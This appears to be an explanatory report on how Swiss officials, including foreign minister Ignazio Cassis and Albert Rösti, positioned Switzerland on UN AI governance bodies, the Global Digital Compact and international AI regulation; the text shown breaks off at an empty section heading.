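# Ignazio Cassis and Swiss positions on UN-level AI governance and the Global Digital Compact

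## Who speaks for Switzerland, and what the UN set up

Ignazio Cassis, a Swiss politician and former physician, has headed the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), Switzerland's foreign ministry, since November 2017. On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, including artificial intelligence (AI), that is annexed to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. The UN then set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence for member states. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and other participants, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

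Swiss ministers and diplomats argued about whether the UN needed new bodies for AI, how much international regulation there should be, and why the work should be based in Geneva. Cassis was often not the speaker, so each speaker's office and authority matter.

### A minister in a cabinet of seven

According to the FDFA's *Head of Department Ignazio Cassis* (2026), Cassis worked as a doctor, served as public health physician of the canton of Ticino from 1997 to 2008, and entered the lower house of parliament in 2007 for the liberal party FDP. Parliament elected him to the government on 20 September 2017, and he took over the foreign ministry on 1 November. He held the country's one-year presidency in 2022. For 2026 he is vice-president and chairs the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. He was still foreign minister in late September 2026, when Swissinfo's *Switzerland maintains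 efforts to find global peace* (2026) covered his work at the UN in New York.

Cassis is associated with digital policy mainly through the Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021-24* (2020). The strategy responds to a request that Claude Béglé, then a member of parliament, filed in September 2017, about a month before Cassis took office. Béglé wanted the government to examine how Switzerland could become the "global epicentre of international governance in the area of cyberspace", and suggested a sort of Geneva Convention for digital matters. The government considered such a convention almost impossible to implement but agreed to write a report, and the lower house passed the request by 113 votes to 78. The strategy covered four fields: digital governance, prosperity and sustainable development, cybersecurity, and "digital self-determination", which concerns people's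 control over their own data.

Cassis signed the strategy's foreword, which mentions AI once, as a technology that opens new possibilities. He gave more room to other questions, including how to strengthen "International Geneva" (the Swiss name for the international organisations, diplomatic missions and NGOs in the city) as a hub for digital governance. The rest of the strategy is the position of the government as a whole, which approved it on 4 November 2020 (Swiss Federal Council, *Promotion of International Geneva and digital self-determination*, 2020).

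The FDFA's *Coherent foreign policy in the digital space* (2020), issued the same day, quotes Cassis as saying that digitalisation is both a tool for his ministry and a subject of foreign policy. The article also calls a system of global governance for the digital space "essential", but this is the department's wording rather than Cassis's, since it appears outside his quoted remarks.

Seven ministers form the Federal Council, and each also runs a department, which the Swiss Federal Council's *A collegiate group since 1848* describes as a dual role. The president is first among equals. Article 177 of the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999) requires the Council to decide as a single body, and Article 12 of the Swiss Confederation's *Government and Administration Organisation Act of 21 March 1997* obliges its members to "represent the decisions of the whole".

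A speech by Cassis on a matter the Council has settled is therefore good evidence of Swiss policy, but not of his personal views. But the constitution lets the Council delegate business to departments and their offices, so a diplomat's intervention in a UN drafting session may not reflect a decision by the seven ministers.

### Who handles AI in Bern

The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) runs Switzerland's relations with the UN, but the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC) and its Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) lead on AI policy. Digital Watch's *The Digital Switzerland Strategy 2025* names OFCOM as lead on the government's approach to regulating AI, in cooperation with the justice ministry, the FDFA and the Federal Chancellery.

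The justice ministry is drafting the law that will bring Switzerland into line with the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OFCOM and the FDFA support the drafting, while DETEC coordinates non-binding measures such as industry standards and voluntary commitments.

The FDFA created a Digitalisation Division in 2021, a step its *Strategic framework* links to the strategy Cassis had introduced. By September 2025, it had moved this work into a section of a broader division. The FDFA's *Transitional phase and new structure* (2025) describes that section as involved in processes to develop international AI rules and puts particular emphasis on Geneva as a hub for digital governance.

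Several people besides Cassis recur in the record:

- Albert Rösti is the federal councillor who heads DETEC. He represented Switzerland at the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Paris in 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). His department and the FDFA received a joint mandate to prepare the 2027 summit in Geneva.
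- Alexandre Fasel, as State Secretary of the FDFA, was the senior diplomat directly under Cassis. A Swiss state secretary is an official, not a member of the government.
- Thomas Schneider carries the title of ambassador but works for OFCOM, as its director of international affairs. He has coordinated Swiss follow-up to the UN's information society summit since 2003, as RegHorizon's *Thomas Schneider* notes, and he chaired the committee that negotiated the Framework Convention.
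- The Swiss missions to the UN in New York and Geneva belong to the FDFA and deliver most of the country's statements in UN negotiations.

Schneider's role spans both diplomacy and AI policy. According to the OECD (*Thomas Schneider*), he leads the Swiss delegation in digital forums at the UN, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) and elsewhere, so Rösti's department speaks for Switzerland on some UN matters. On other occasions the president does, as when Guy Parmelin appealed for cooperation before the General Assembly in September 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss president calls for unity at UN*, 2026).

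### From an expert group to two UN bodies

The UN process began in 2018, when the Secretary-General launched an expert group, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, on the initiative of Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and private backers. Switzerland helped fund the panel, and Doris Leuthard, a former Swiss minister, was a member. In 2020 the Secretary-General issued a roadmap based on the panel's report, with the first proposal for an advisory body on AI.

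The UN set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity for 12 months, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. It published an interim report in December 2023. In April 2024 Sweden and Zambia, which were steering the Compact negotiations, circulated the "zero draft", the first full text for governments to negotiate.

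The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI released its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, after more than 50 consultation sessions, according to *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation that follows UN talks. The report makes seven recommendations. It represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Three days after the report came out, governments adopted the Compact, which treated the seven recommendations very unevenly.

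| Advisory Body's recommendation | What governments did in the Compact |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | Took it up: they decided to establish the Scientific Panel |
| A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | Took it up: they decided to start the Global Dialogue, later fixed at once a year |
| An AI standards exchange, to map existing standards and find gaps | Took up the aim only: they called on standards bodies to work together |
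| A capacity development network, linking training centres | Took up the aim only: they promised support for AI skills and capacity, mostly through existing channels |
| A global fund for AI | Deferred it: they asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that took the proposal into account |
| A global AI data framework | Chose a broader route: they requested a working group on data governance in general |
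| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Chose a broader route: they asked for a proposal to build an office for digital technology out of the existing technology envoy's office |

Only the first two became distinct institutions for AI. The proposals that would have needed money or a permanent staff devoted to AI were weakened or broadened.

The final report's influence on any of this is doubtful. OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the seven recommendations with giving "inspiration" to the states that adopted the Compact. But diplomats had been negotiating the text since the spring, and the three days between the report and the Compact's adoption were too short for redrafting. The interim report and the consultations around it are more likely to have influenced the text.

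The United Nations' *Summit of the Future* describes adoption by consensus, with seven countries holding out after they failed to pass a last-minute amendment to the Pact.

The Compact left the details of both bodies open, and governments took another eleven months to agree on them. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's president formally launched the Dialogue at a high-level meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* reported.

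The Scientific Panel first met in March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva.

### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), tightly limits both bodies and excludes military AI from its scope.

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may come from the same country or employer, and none may be UN staff. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The United Nations (2026) counted more than 2,600 candidates for the first group. That group's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

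The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can tell governments what the evidence indicates about a danger, but has no mandate to tell them which law to pass. The resolution does not give it the right to inspect a company or demand access to a model. The General Assembly can hear from the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year.

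The co-chairs have been blunter in interviews. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* quotes Bengio as saying that the world lacks the right national or international tools to govern AI. Ressa called the UN the body that could deal with the technology, then asked, "will its Member States move?", a decision the mandate leaves to them.

They are supposed to discuss it at the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York and always alongside an existing UN event. Companies, civil society, researchers and technical experts take part as well as governments. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of different national approaches.

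The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write their own non-binding summary at the end. At the first session, Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, though the Dialogue has no power to make red lines binding.

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms. Until then, both depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

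Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praised the two mechanisms for their ambition and design. Getting nearly every government to agree on anything about AI in 2025 was ambitious. But neither body can make binding rules, and the resolution gives neither a way to gain that power without a new decision by member states.

### The older forums

The UN already had meetings and committees on digital issues, several of them in Geneva, and Swiss diplomats later cited these when they questioned the need for new bodies.

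The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 and produced the UN's first broad set of commitments on digital technology. The name now also covers the follow-up, including a yearly WSIS Forum in Geneva and a full review every ten years, most recently in 2025. According to the Swiss strategy of 2020, Switzerland played a key role in getting the involvement of business, science and civil society accepted at both summits.

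WSIS created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting at which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss digital policy. The meeting moves from country to country, but the forum's secretariat is in Geneva. Switzerland helped fund the forum's launch and hosted it in 2017, when it had lost momentum and importance.

The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development is a committee of member states under the UN's Economic and Social Council. It meets in Geneva and reviews progress on the WSIS commitments each year. Governments also gave it the working group on data governance that they requested in the Compact, the clearest case of their giving a new digital task to an existing institution.

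## Whether the UN needed new bodies for AI

From 2019 to April 2024, Swiss officials repeatedly asked the UN to adapt its existing forums before adding new ones. Governments created the two AI bodies anyway, and by July 2025 Switzerland was proposing UN language that looked forward to both bodies. The Swiss texts on this question were issued in the name of the country or its government. Cassis is not named as the speaker in any of them, and some came from OFCOM, which is outside his ministry.

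### The Swiss case, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, the expert group that Switzerland had helped to launch, proposed three models for organising global work on digital issues. The *Initial Comments from the Swiss Government*, dated 16 September 2019, backed "IGF+", an enlarged Internet Governance Forum that would have policy networks working between the yearly meetings, a strategic advisory group to help coordinate follow-up, and an "incubator and accelerator" to develop practical solutions. Swiss officials saw some merit in a rival model, "Co-Gov", but wanted the Secretary-General to put IGF+ first.

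The expert group had called for AI systems that people can explain and be held accountable for, with audits against engineering and ethical standards. Switzerland also suggested that the Forum bring together the many bodies writing AI standards to exchange good practice and pool their work in areas such as certification. The Forum would have coordinated these bodies but not assessed AI itself.

The same comments conceded that the Forum needed "substantive improvements" to meet growing demands. This weakens the Swiss case against new bodies, which depends on the existing ones being able to do the work.

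Switzerland's *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact*, submitted on 30 April 2023, took the same approach. It described the Forum as "best placed" to host regular discussion of the Compact's follow-up, because the Forum has a UN mandate and is open to all groups. The UN technology envoy's existing office would be the contact point inside the organisation. Other work could go through the WSIS Forum and the WSIS "action lines", the themes under which UN agencies carry out the summit's commitments. On AI, the submission offered principles for regulation and listed projects at UNESCO, the ITU and the Council of Europe, but proposed no new institution.

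Negotiations on the Compact's structure followed in early 2024. The *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2024), delivered in New York on 29 February, asked for a preamble that would embed the Compact in the WSIS framework. The Swiss delegation feared that governments would otherwise reopen principles they had settled in 2003 and 2005. It wanted new language on a few subjects, including "the challenges and promises of AI", but no new bodies. It suggested that the Commission on Science and Technology for Development and the main UN agencies could draw up a plan of action, and that the Internet Governance Forum could review progress.

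Five weeks later, on 5 April, Switzerland's *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2024) called the full zero draft "a very good basis" for negotiation but objected to its institutional parts. Its phrase "unnecessary new architecture" refers to the draft's arrangements for following up and reviewing the Compact as a whole, including a high-level General Assembly meeting every two years. Switzerland wanted governments to rework these arrangements in depth.

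Switzerland used milder wording on AI. It said governments "must" make use of existing institutions when considering additional AI entities, and that they should complete an "in-depth gap-analysis" before discussing how to carry out the functions the Advisory Body had identified in its interim report. Switzerland did not dispute the functions themselves, and it did not reject the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue by name.

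### Would duplication hurt small states most?

The Swiss delegation warned on 5 April that overlapping bodies would make the system "more complex and less inclusive", especially for smaller countries and those with few resources. A mission with a handful of diplomats can't send a specialist to every meeting, as a large foreign ministry can, so each new forum means either more work for its staff or more meetings it misses. Companies and civil society groups with small budgets have the same problem.

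The delegation's other concern was that governments negotiating a new body might close it to non-governmental groups, which the older forums already admitted. The Swiss noted that many of the draft's proposals were addressed to such groups, so the Compact would work only if they could take part and comment on the text in writing.

The small states at the session were less worried. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), an automatic transcript from 5 April, Singapore spoke for a group of 55 of them. The group supported building the AI section on the Advisory Body's work and was ready to consider the follow-up proposals, provided they drew on WSIS and the Forum and avoided duplication. On its own behalf, Singapore welcomed the biennial meeting and urged delegations not to weaken the draft. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries,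 called the AI proposals "a good basis", but it too wanted new mechanisms to fill real gaps or strengthen existing arrangements, and it pointed to the UN's shortage of cash.

Other countries shared the concern about cost, but those it was meant to protect gave it less weight than Switzerland did. The positions closest to Switzerland's came from richer governments. The EU, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada all warned against duplication that day. Canada asked for a "detailed and comprehensive mapping exercise" of existing initiatives, which is close to the Swiss gap analysis. The United Kingdom was more specific than Switzerland, saying that the Panel and a yearly dialogue needed more discussion before they were set up.

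### The case for new bodies

The Advisory Body's best-known argument is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) repeats this figure. Those countries will use AI systems and live with their effects, but others are writing the principles. A forum in which every state has a seat would correct this.

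The count is a good argument for doing the work at the UN. It is weaker evidence that the UN needed a new body, because the seven initiatives, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, were all outside the UN. WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum were already open to every country. To answer the Swiss objection, supporters of the new bodies also have to show that the existing forums could not do what was needed.

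Creating the Panel was justified because none of the WSIS forums was set up to have independent scientists assess the evidence on AI every year. Secretary-General Guterres argued that the Panel would let all member states, "regardless of their technological capacity", take part on an equal footing, in remarks reported by the Associated Press and carried by The Republic. A government without its own AI experts has little means of checking what companies or richer governments tell it. Using one shared assessment may well take fewer resources than trying to follow the research alone, in which case the Swiss argument about small states would support the Panel.

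The Dialogue is harder to defend on these grounds, since the Internet Governance Forum already offered a yearly discussion of digital policy that was open to everyone. Switzerland valued the Forum because governments share it with others, but that openness gave governments that wanted states to lead a reason to want something else. In the April session, the Group of 77 and China insisted on respect for sovereignty and on government leadership in public policy for the digital space. China, speaking separately, wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for AI governance and member states to drive the follow-up to the Compact.

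Time was also a consideration. Chola Milambo of Zambia, who was steering the talks with Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden, told delegates that the pace of AI development required action and that "this can't be business as usual". A thorough gap analysis would have taken months, and the Compact was due in September.

Costa Rica made a different criticism in the same session. It welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue but asked where governments would take the decisions that the two bodies were supposed to inform. It saw a "vacuum" there and wanted a dedicated body for emerging technologies, but the final design did not provide a place for those decisions.

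### The American objection and the vote on the Panel

In April 2024 the United States took a position much like Switzerland's. The US delegate said that any recommendations for UN governance of AI should rest on rigorous analysis, fit existing UN mandates and not repeat work under way elsewhere. Under the Trump administration, the United States came to object on principle.

When the General Assembly was due to appoint the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Its representative said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that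 will decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

This objection is wrong as a description of the Panel, which has no regulatory power, but it is more serious as a worry about where the process leads. Shared findings and a yearly meeting can create expectations that later become rules, and each country has one vote in the General Assembly regardless of how much AI it develops. A government whose companies lead the field has reason to resist the new bodies while they are still weak.

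The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the only other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia.

Switzerland almost certainly voted in favour. The UN's account of the meeting names only the four countries that voted no or abstained, and Switzerland is not one of them. It also joined a statement that Cyprus read for the EU and several partners, welcoming the Panel and urging its members to protect their independence. The Associated Press reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. Some doubt remains because 72 countries cast no vote, and because Ukraine joined the same statement and still abstained.

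### Switzerland and the new bodies in 2025

After governments agreed in the Compact to create the two bodies, they debated how to design them. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records that member states held consultations on 17 January and 19 February 2025, with a separate session for other participants on 18 February. On 6 May, while these talks continued, the Swiss mission in New York addressed a special meeting on AI at the UN's Economic and Social Council. Switzerland's *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025) opened by saying that AI's immense opportunities could be fully realised only through strong and inclusive partnerships.

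Switzerland was more specific in the twenty-year review of WSIS, which took place at the same time. *Swiss language proposals for zero draft July 2025* (2025), signed by Jorge Cancio of OFCOM, offered negotiators draft paragraphs, including one in which governments would "look forward" to the establishment of the Panel and the start of the Dialogue.

This is good evidence that Switzerland had accepted both bodies, but it does little to show that it was enthusiastic about them. Cancio explained in the covering letter that the proposals reaffirmed what governments had already agreed, so as not to reopen settled questions in a "challenging environment". Anyone following that rule would have included the Panel and the Dialogue, whatever they thought of them.

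In the rest of the document, Switzerland pursued its older aims. It proposed bringing the follow-up to the Compact into WSIS through a joint roadmap and asking the UN agencies in charge of the action lines to include AI in their plans. The Internet Governance Forum would keep its mandate and receive some money from the UN's core budget as well as voluntary contributions. Switzerland also welcomed the Forum's Leadership Panel, which the UN had added since 2019, as a step towards the IGF+ model Switzerland had backed that year. In an online session on 29 July, *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025) repeated the call for a joint roadmap and for an outcome that avoided duplication.

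The negotiators' zero draft for the WSIS review gave Switzerland much of this, including the joint roadmap and a permanent Forum. It also proposed two new AI initiatives, a research programme and a fellowship for government officials. The General Assembly had established the Panel by then. Switzerland called the research programme "an interesting idea" but asked how its work would differ from the Panel's and which UN office would run it. Switzerland had made the same argument against duplication in 2024, but now the Panel was one of the existing institutions it did not want others to duplicate.

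Switzerland argued that a new UN structure for the fellowship would need money and staff that the draft ruled out. It suggested working with established trainers and gave DiploFoundation, which runs courses on digital policy for diplomats, as the prime example. Diplo has long experience in this field, but Switzerland was not a neutral judge. Its cheaper option would send work to a foundation it had promised, in its 2023 submission, to keep supporting.

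### What became of the Swiss demands

The table compares the Swiss position of 5 April 2024 with the Compact and with resolution 79/325 on the two bodies.

| Swiss position, April 2024 | Compact, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make use of existing institutions before adding AI entities | Created two new AI bodies, but gave the data governance group to an existing commission | Placed the Dialogue alongside existing UN events |
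| Carry out a gap analysis first | Went ahead three days after the Advisory Body's final report | Settled how the bodies would work, with their creation already decided |
| Rework the follow-up to the Compact | Provided for a high-level review in the session that opens in September 2027 | Linked the Dialogue's results to that review |
| Spare smaller countries extra cost and complexity | Added a new yearly meeting to the calendar | Limited it to two days, with no guaranteed funding |
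| Include non-governmental groups | Opened the Dialogue to them | Confirmed their participation |

Switzerland wanted governments to study the gaps in AI governance before deciding whether they needed new bodies, but it did not get that sequence. Although the Advisory Body's final report examined gaps, including the absence of 118 countries from seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, it came too late to be the basis for discussion that the Swiss had requested.

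Switzerland did better on the form the bodies took, which addresses several of its concerns about cost and access. But it cannot take much of the credit, because six other governments or blocs also asked for restraint on the same day in April 2024.

The EU's path was similar. In April 2024 it opposed entities that duplicated existing ones. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the two mechanisms would soon be "valuable tools" for discussing AI at the UN, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Group of 77 and China said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, so supporters of a stronger UN role also compromised on the modest design.

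Switzerland most likely accepted a decision it had wanted to postpone, on terms it found acceptable. There is little sign that it had changed its mind. It had never opposed the functions of the two bodies, and it kept making the duplication argument after they were created. It also did practical work for them, organising a consultation in Geneva with the ITU before the first Dialogue. The EU thanked both for this in its *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

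Switzerland does not support every UN text on AI. On 25 November 2026 it voted against a Russian draft on AI governance, as did Norway and Japan, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which did not give the Swiss reasons. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI and dealt with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes.

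Zambia, which had helped guide the Compact to adoption in 2024, abstained. It said that developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. The Swiss delegation had predicted much the same problem.

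## How much international regulation Switzerland wants

Switzerland supports international rules on AI, including a binding treaty, although it was wary of new UN bodies. It wants the rules to protect human rights, build on existing law and leave room for national choices and innovation. By late 2026 the debate had shifted to the most capable AI systems. The UN Secretary-General, other governments and some Swiss members of parliament wanted stricter rules for these systems than the Federal Council would promise.

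### The principles of 2023

In its submission of 30 April 2023 on the Compact, Switzerland listed principles for any international regulation of AI. The first was to build on existing international law, "expanding and concretizing it only where necessary". Governments would first work out how their existing treaties, for instance on human rights and the conduct of war, apply when an AI system makes or influences a decision. Anyone who wanted a new rule would have to show why it was necessary.

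Rules should also deal, "wherever possible", with the harmful effects of AI rather than the technology itself. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for example, covers a biased program as well as a biased manager, and it doesn't go out of date when developers change their methods. By contrast, a duty to test every model above a certain level of capability regulates the technology, since it applies before the model has harmed anyone and regardless of its purpose.

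Switzerland wanted international agreements to include ways of putting them into practice, but with "as much leeway as possible" for states to design their own. A state might, for example, pass a single AI law or amend its rules on medicine, transport and finance. According to *Geneva as a stage*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, Switzerland prefers to legislate sector by sector at home, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights.

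Researchers, finally, should face no "unnecessary requirements" as long as their work respects human dignity and human rights.

Switzerland still wanted some regulation of AI. It suggested specific requirements for governments' own use of AI, wanted regulators to assess the impact and risks of AI systems beforehand, and mentioned "systemic risks" to democracy and society. But most of the principles contain a qualifier such as "where necessary", and Switzerland didn't define what would make a new rule necessary, so a government could accept all the principles and still argue for a strict treaty on dangerous AI.

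### Why Switzerland backed a binding treaty

The Framework Convention is the best test of these principles, because Schneider chaired the committee that drafted it between June 2022 and March 2024. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025.

| Swiss principle, 2023 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Build on existing international law | Starts from states' existing human rights obligations and adds duties for AI, such as transparency |
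| Regulate harmful effects | Covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with measures graded by how severe and likely the harm is |
| Leave states latitude | Lets each state apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or deal with them by "other appropriate measures" |
| Include ways of putting rules into practice | Obliges states to have an oversight mechanism and to report to a conference of the parties |
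| Spare research | Exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The match is close, but Schneider was chairing talks among dozens of governments. Some of them, including the United States, also wanted freedom to decide how to treat private companies.

Switzerland is wary of global rules that cover too much or prescribe national law too closely, but a binding treaty can avoid both problems. Switzerland also has practical reasons to want such a treaty. As a non-member of the EU, it has no vote on EU law, and SATW notes that the Convention makes the Swiss approach compatible with those of other countries. A small state also has more to gain than a large one from rules that bind everybody, although this is an inference and not a reason the government gave.

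In December 2019, well before the talks began, the Federal Council told the international law directorate of Cassis's ministry (the FDFA, or EDA in German) to examine how international rules on AI come about. The ministry's resulting report, *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationales Regelwerk*, includes a section on a mandate to negotiate a binding Council of Europe instrument.

The Convention is arguably easy to support because it leaves so much to each state, and Switzerland has yet to take on even these obligations. It intends to ratify the Convention, and the government planned to have a draft law ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. The consultation had not yet begun in early October, when 30 members of parliament formed a group on AI, as Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported.

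### Cassis in the Security Council

Switzerland held an elected seat on the UN Security Council in 2023 and 2024, and presided over the Council in October 2024. On 11 October, Cassis said he hoped to secure a Council declaration on science. He argued that governments had to set rules and limits early enough to prevent "a new type of conflict", according to The Swiss Times' *Cassis wants UN Security Council commitment to science* (2024).

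Ten days later he chaired the Council's meeting on scientific developments and security. His main example was neurotechnology, devices that read or alter activity in the brain and nerves. According to aplusforpeace.ch (2024), the Swiss government's site on its Council term, he warned that it could soon improve soldiers' precision, stamina and pain tolerance, and that combining it with AI would allow very fast decisions in war. The Council also heard about the field's benefits for patients from Jocelyne Bloch and Grégoire Courtine, two of the scientists he had invited, who had used an implant to help a person with a spinal cord injury walk again.

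Cassis wanted states to uphold the UN Charter, humanitarian law and the principles of humanity in the face of these risks. He told the Council that it had "a duty to invest in anticipation" and recommended that the Secretary-General brief it regularly on scientific advances.

The Council then adopted a presidential statement that Switzerland had drafted, its first on the effects of scientific developments on peace and security. Such a statement needs the agreement of all 15 members but does not have the force of a binding resolution. According to the Swiss government's *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security* (2024), the members agreed on three things:

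- The Council remains responsible for peace and security under the Charter, and scientific developments matter to that task.
- States must keep scientific breakthroughs and their uses in line with international law.
- The Council will try to anticipate such developments and take science into account more systematically.

This commits the Council to pay attention but creates no rule on AI or neurotechnology. The Swiss summary does not list Cassis's proposal for regular briefings among what the members agreed. Even so, the United States, China and Russia all had to accept the text, and most proposals on AI cannot count on agreement from all three.

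The Council returned to AI in December 2024, under the American presidency, and in September 2025, under the South Korean one. It's hard to credit the Swiss statement with either meeting, since Britain had already put AI on the agenda in July 2023.

Cassis's remark about defining "rules and limits" suggests that he saw some need for new rules, and the FDFA wrote in its account of the meeting that governments should strengthen or develop regulations "as required". Neither specified what those rules should be.

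### Human control and responsibility

Swiss diplomats took up the legal side of this argument in two later statements. According to aplusforpeace.ch, Thomas Gürber, the FDFA's deputy state secretary, read one of them, *L'intelligence artificielle et le maintien de la paix et de la sécurité* (2024), at the December 2024 meeting. He called international law an "immutable framework" that applies fully to AI, and said that "effective rules are essential" and that the Council members leading AI development had a particular responsibility. He considered human oversight essential, along with checks by developers and users for harm to human rights.

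Switzerland was no longer on the Security Council in September 2025 but took part in its open debate on AI. In a statement titled *Intelligence artificielle et paix et sécurité internationales* (2025), the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations described several ways in which people could lose control. AI systems may decide too fast for anyone to supervise them, and armed forces may rely on them too heavily. It may be unclear who is responsible when the law is broken, and an undetected bias may distort the judgement of the people in charge. The mission argued that states could act at once because AI was not developing "in a legal vacuum".

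This is correct but incomplete. An army that attacks civilians on the advice of an AI system breaks the same rule as an army that does so without AI. But the mission's own examples show that existing law may fail when nobody can establish who was responsible for an attack, because a court then has no one to apply the rule to.

The mission accepted that there could be gaps and praised the Framework Convention for aiming to fill those "that could result from rapid technological advances". But the Convention does not cover national defence, so it can't close the gaps in the use of force that the mission had just described. The mission supported Guterres's recommendation that states hold inclusive talks on military AI to address those gaps.

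### Rösti and "minimal" regulation

Albert Rösti, whose department leads on AI policy, spoke about AI to three audiences in Geneva in July 2026. His statements are the clearest recent evidence of how much regulation the government wants, but some count for more than others.

On 6 July, at the first Global Dialogue, Cassis called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that promotes human rights online and that Switzerland chaired that year. He said the UN should set an example in its own practices and that AI had to be firmly anchored in human rights. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he also named threats, including arbitrary surveillance and disinformation.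 Because he spoke for the whole coalition, the speech is weaker evidence of specifically Swiss priorities than his later remarks.

Two days later, Rösti opened the ITU's AI for Good summit, which is mostly about practical uses of AI. In the official text of his speech, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, he did not mention regulation but said that responsible innovation and technological progress "are not competing objectives" and that AI's development should remain trustworthy and inclusive (Rösti, 2026).

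Rösti told journalists that international governance was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). According to Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026), he also said it was up to the UN to present this minimal regulation, and he wanted the industry to have a system for certifying companies' good practice. He did not want the final message of the 2027 Geneva summit to focus on the threats from AI.

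On 15 September, in Bern, Rösti again said Switzerland favours "minimal" regulation to avoid holding back innovation, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026). Several heads of technology companies had just called for a slowdown so that people could better understand the threats.

"Minimal" could mean few rules or weak ones. A treaty that banned only a few extremely dangerous practices would be short but very strict. Rösti's concern for innovation and his interest in certification suggest light requirements, but certification could be demanding, depending on who checks and whether a company can operate without it.

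Rösti's position still differs from that of the Trump administration, which objects to the UN working on AI governance at all. He wants the UN to produce a minimum set of rules. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the power to set such rules, so his proposal would require a further decision by member states, and perhaps the kind of new UN process that Switzerland had been reluctant to start.

### The case for stricter rules

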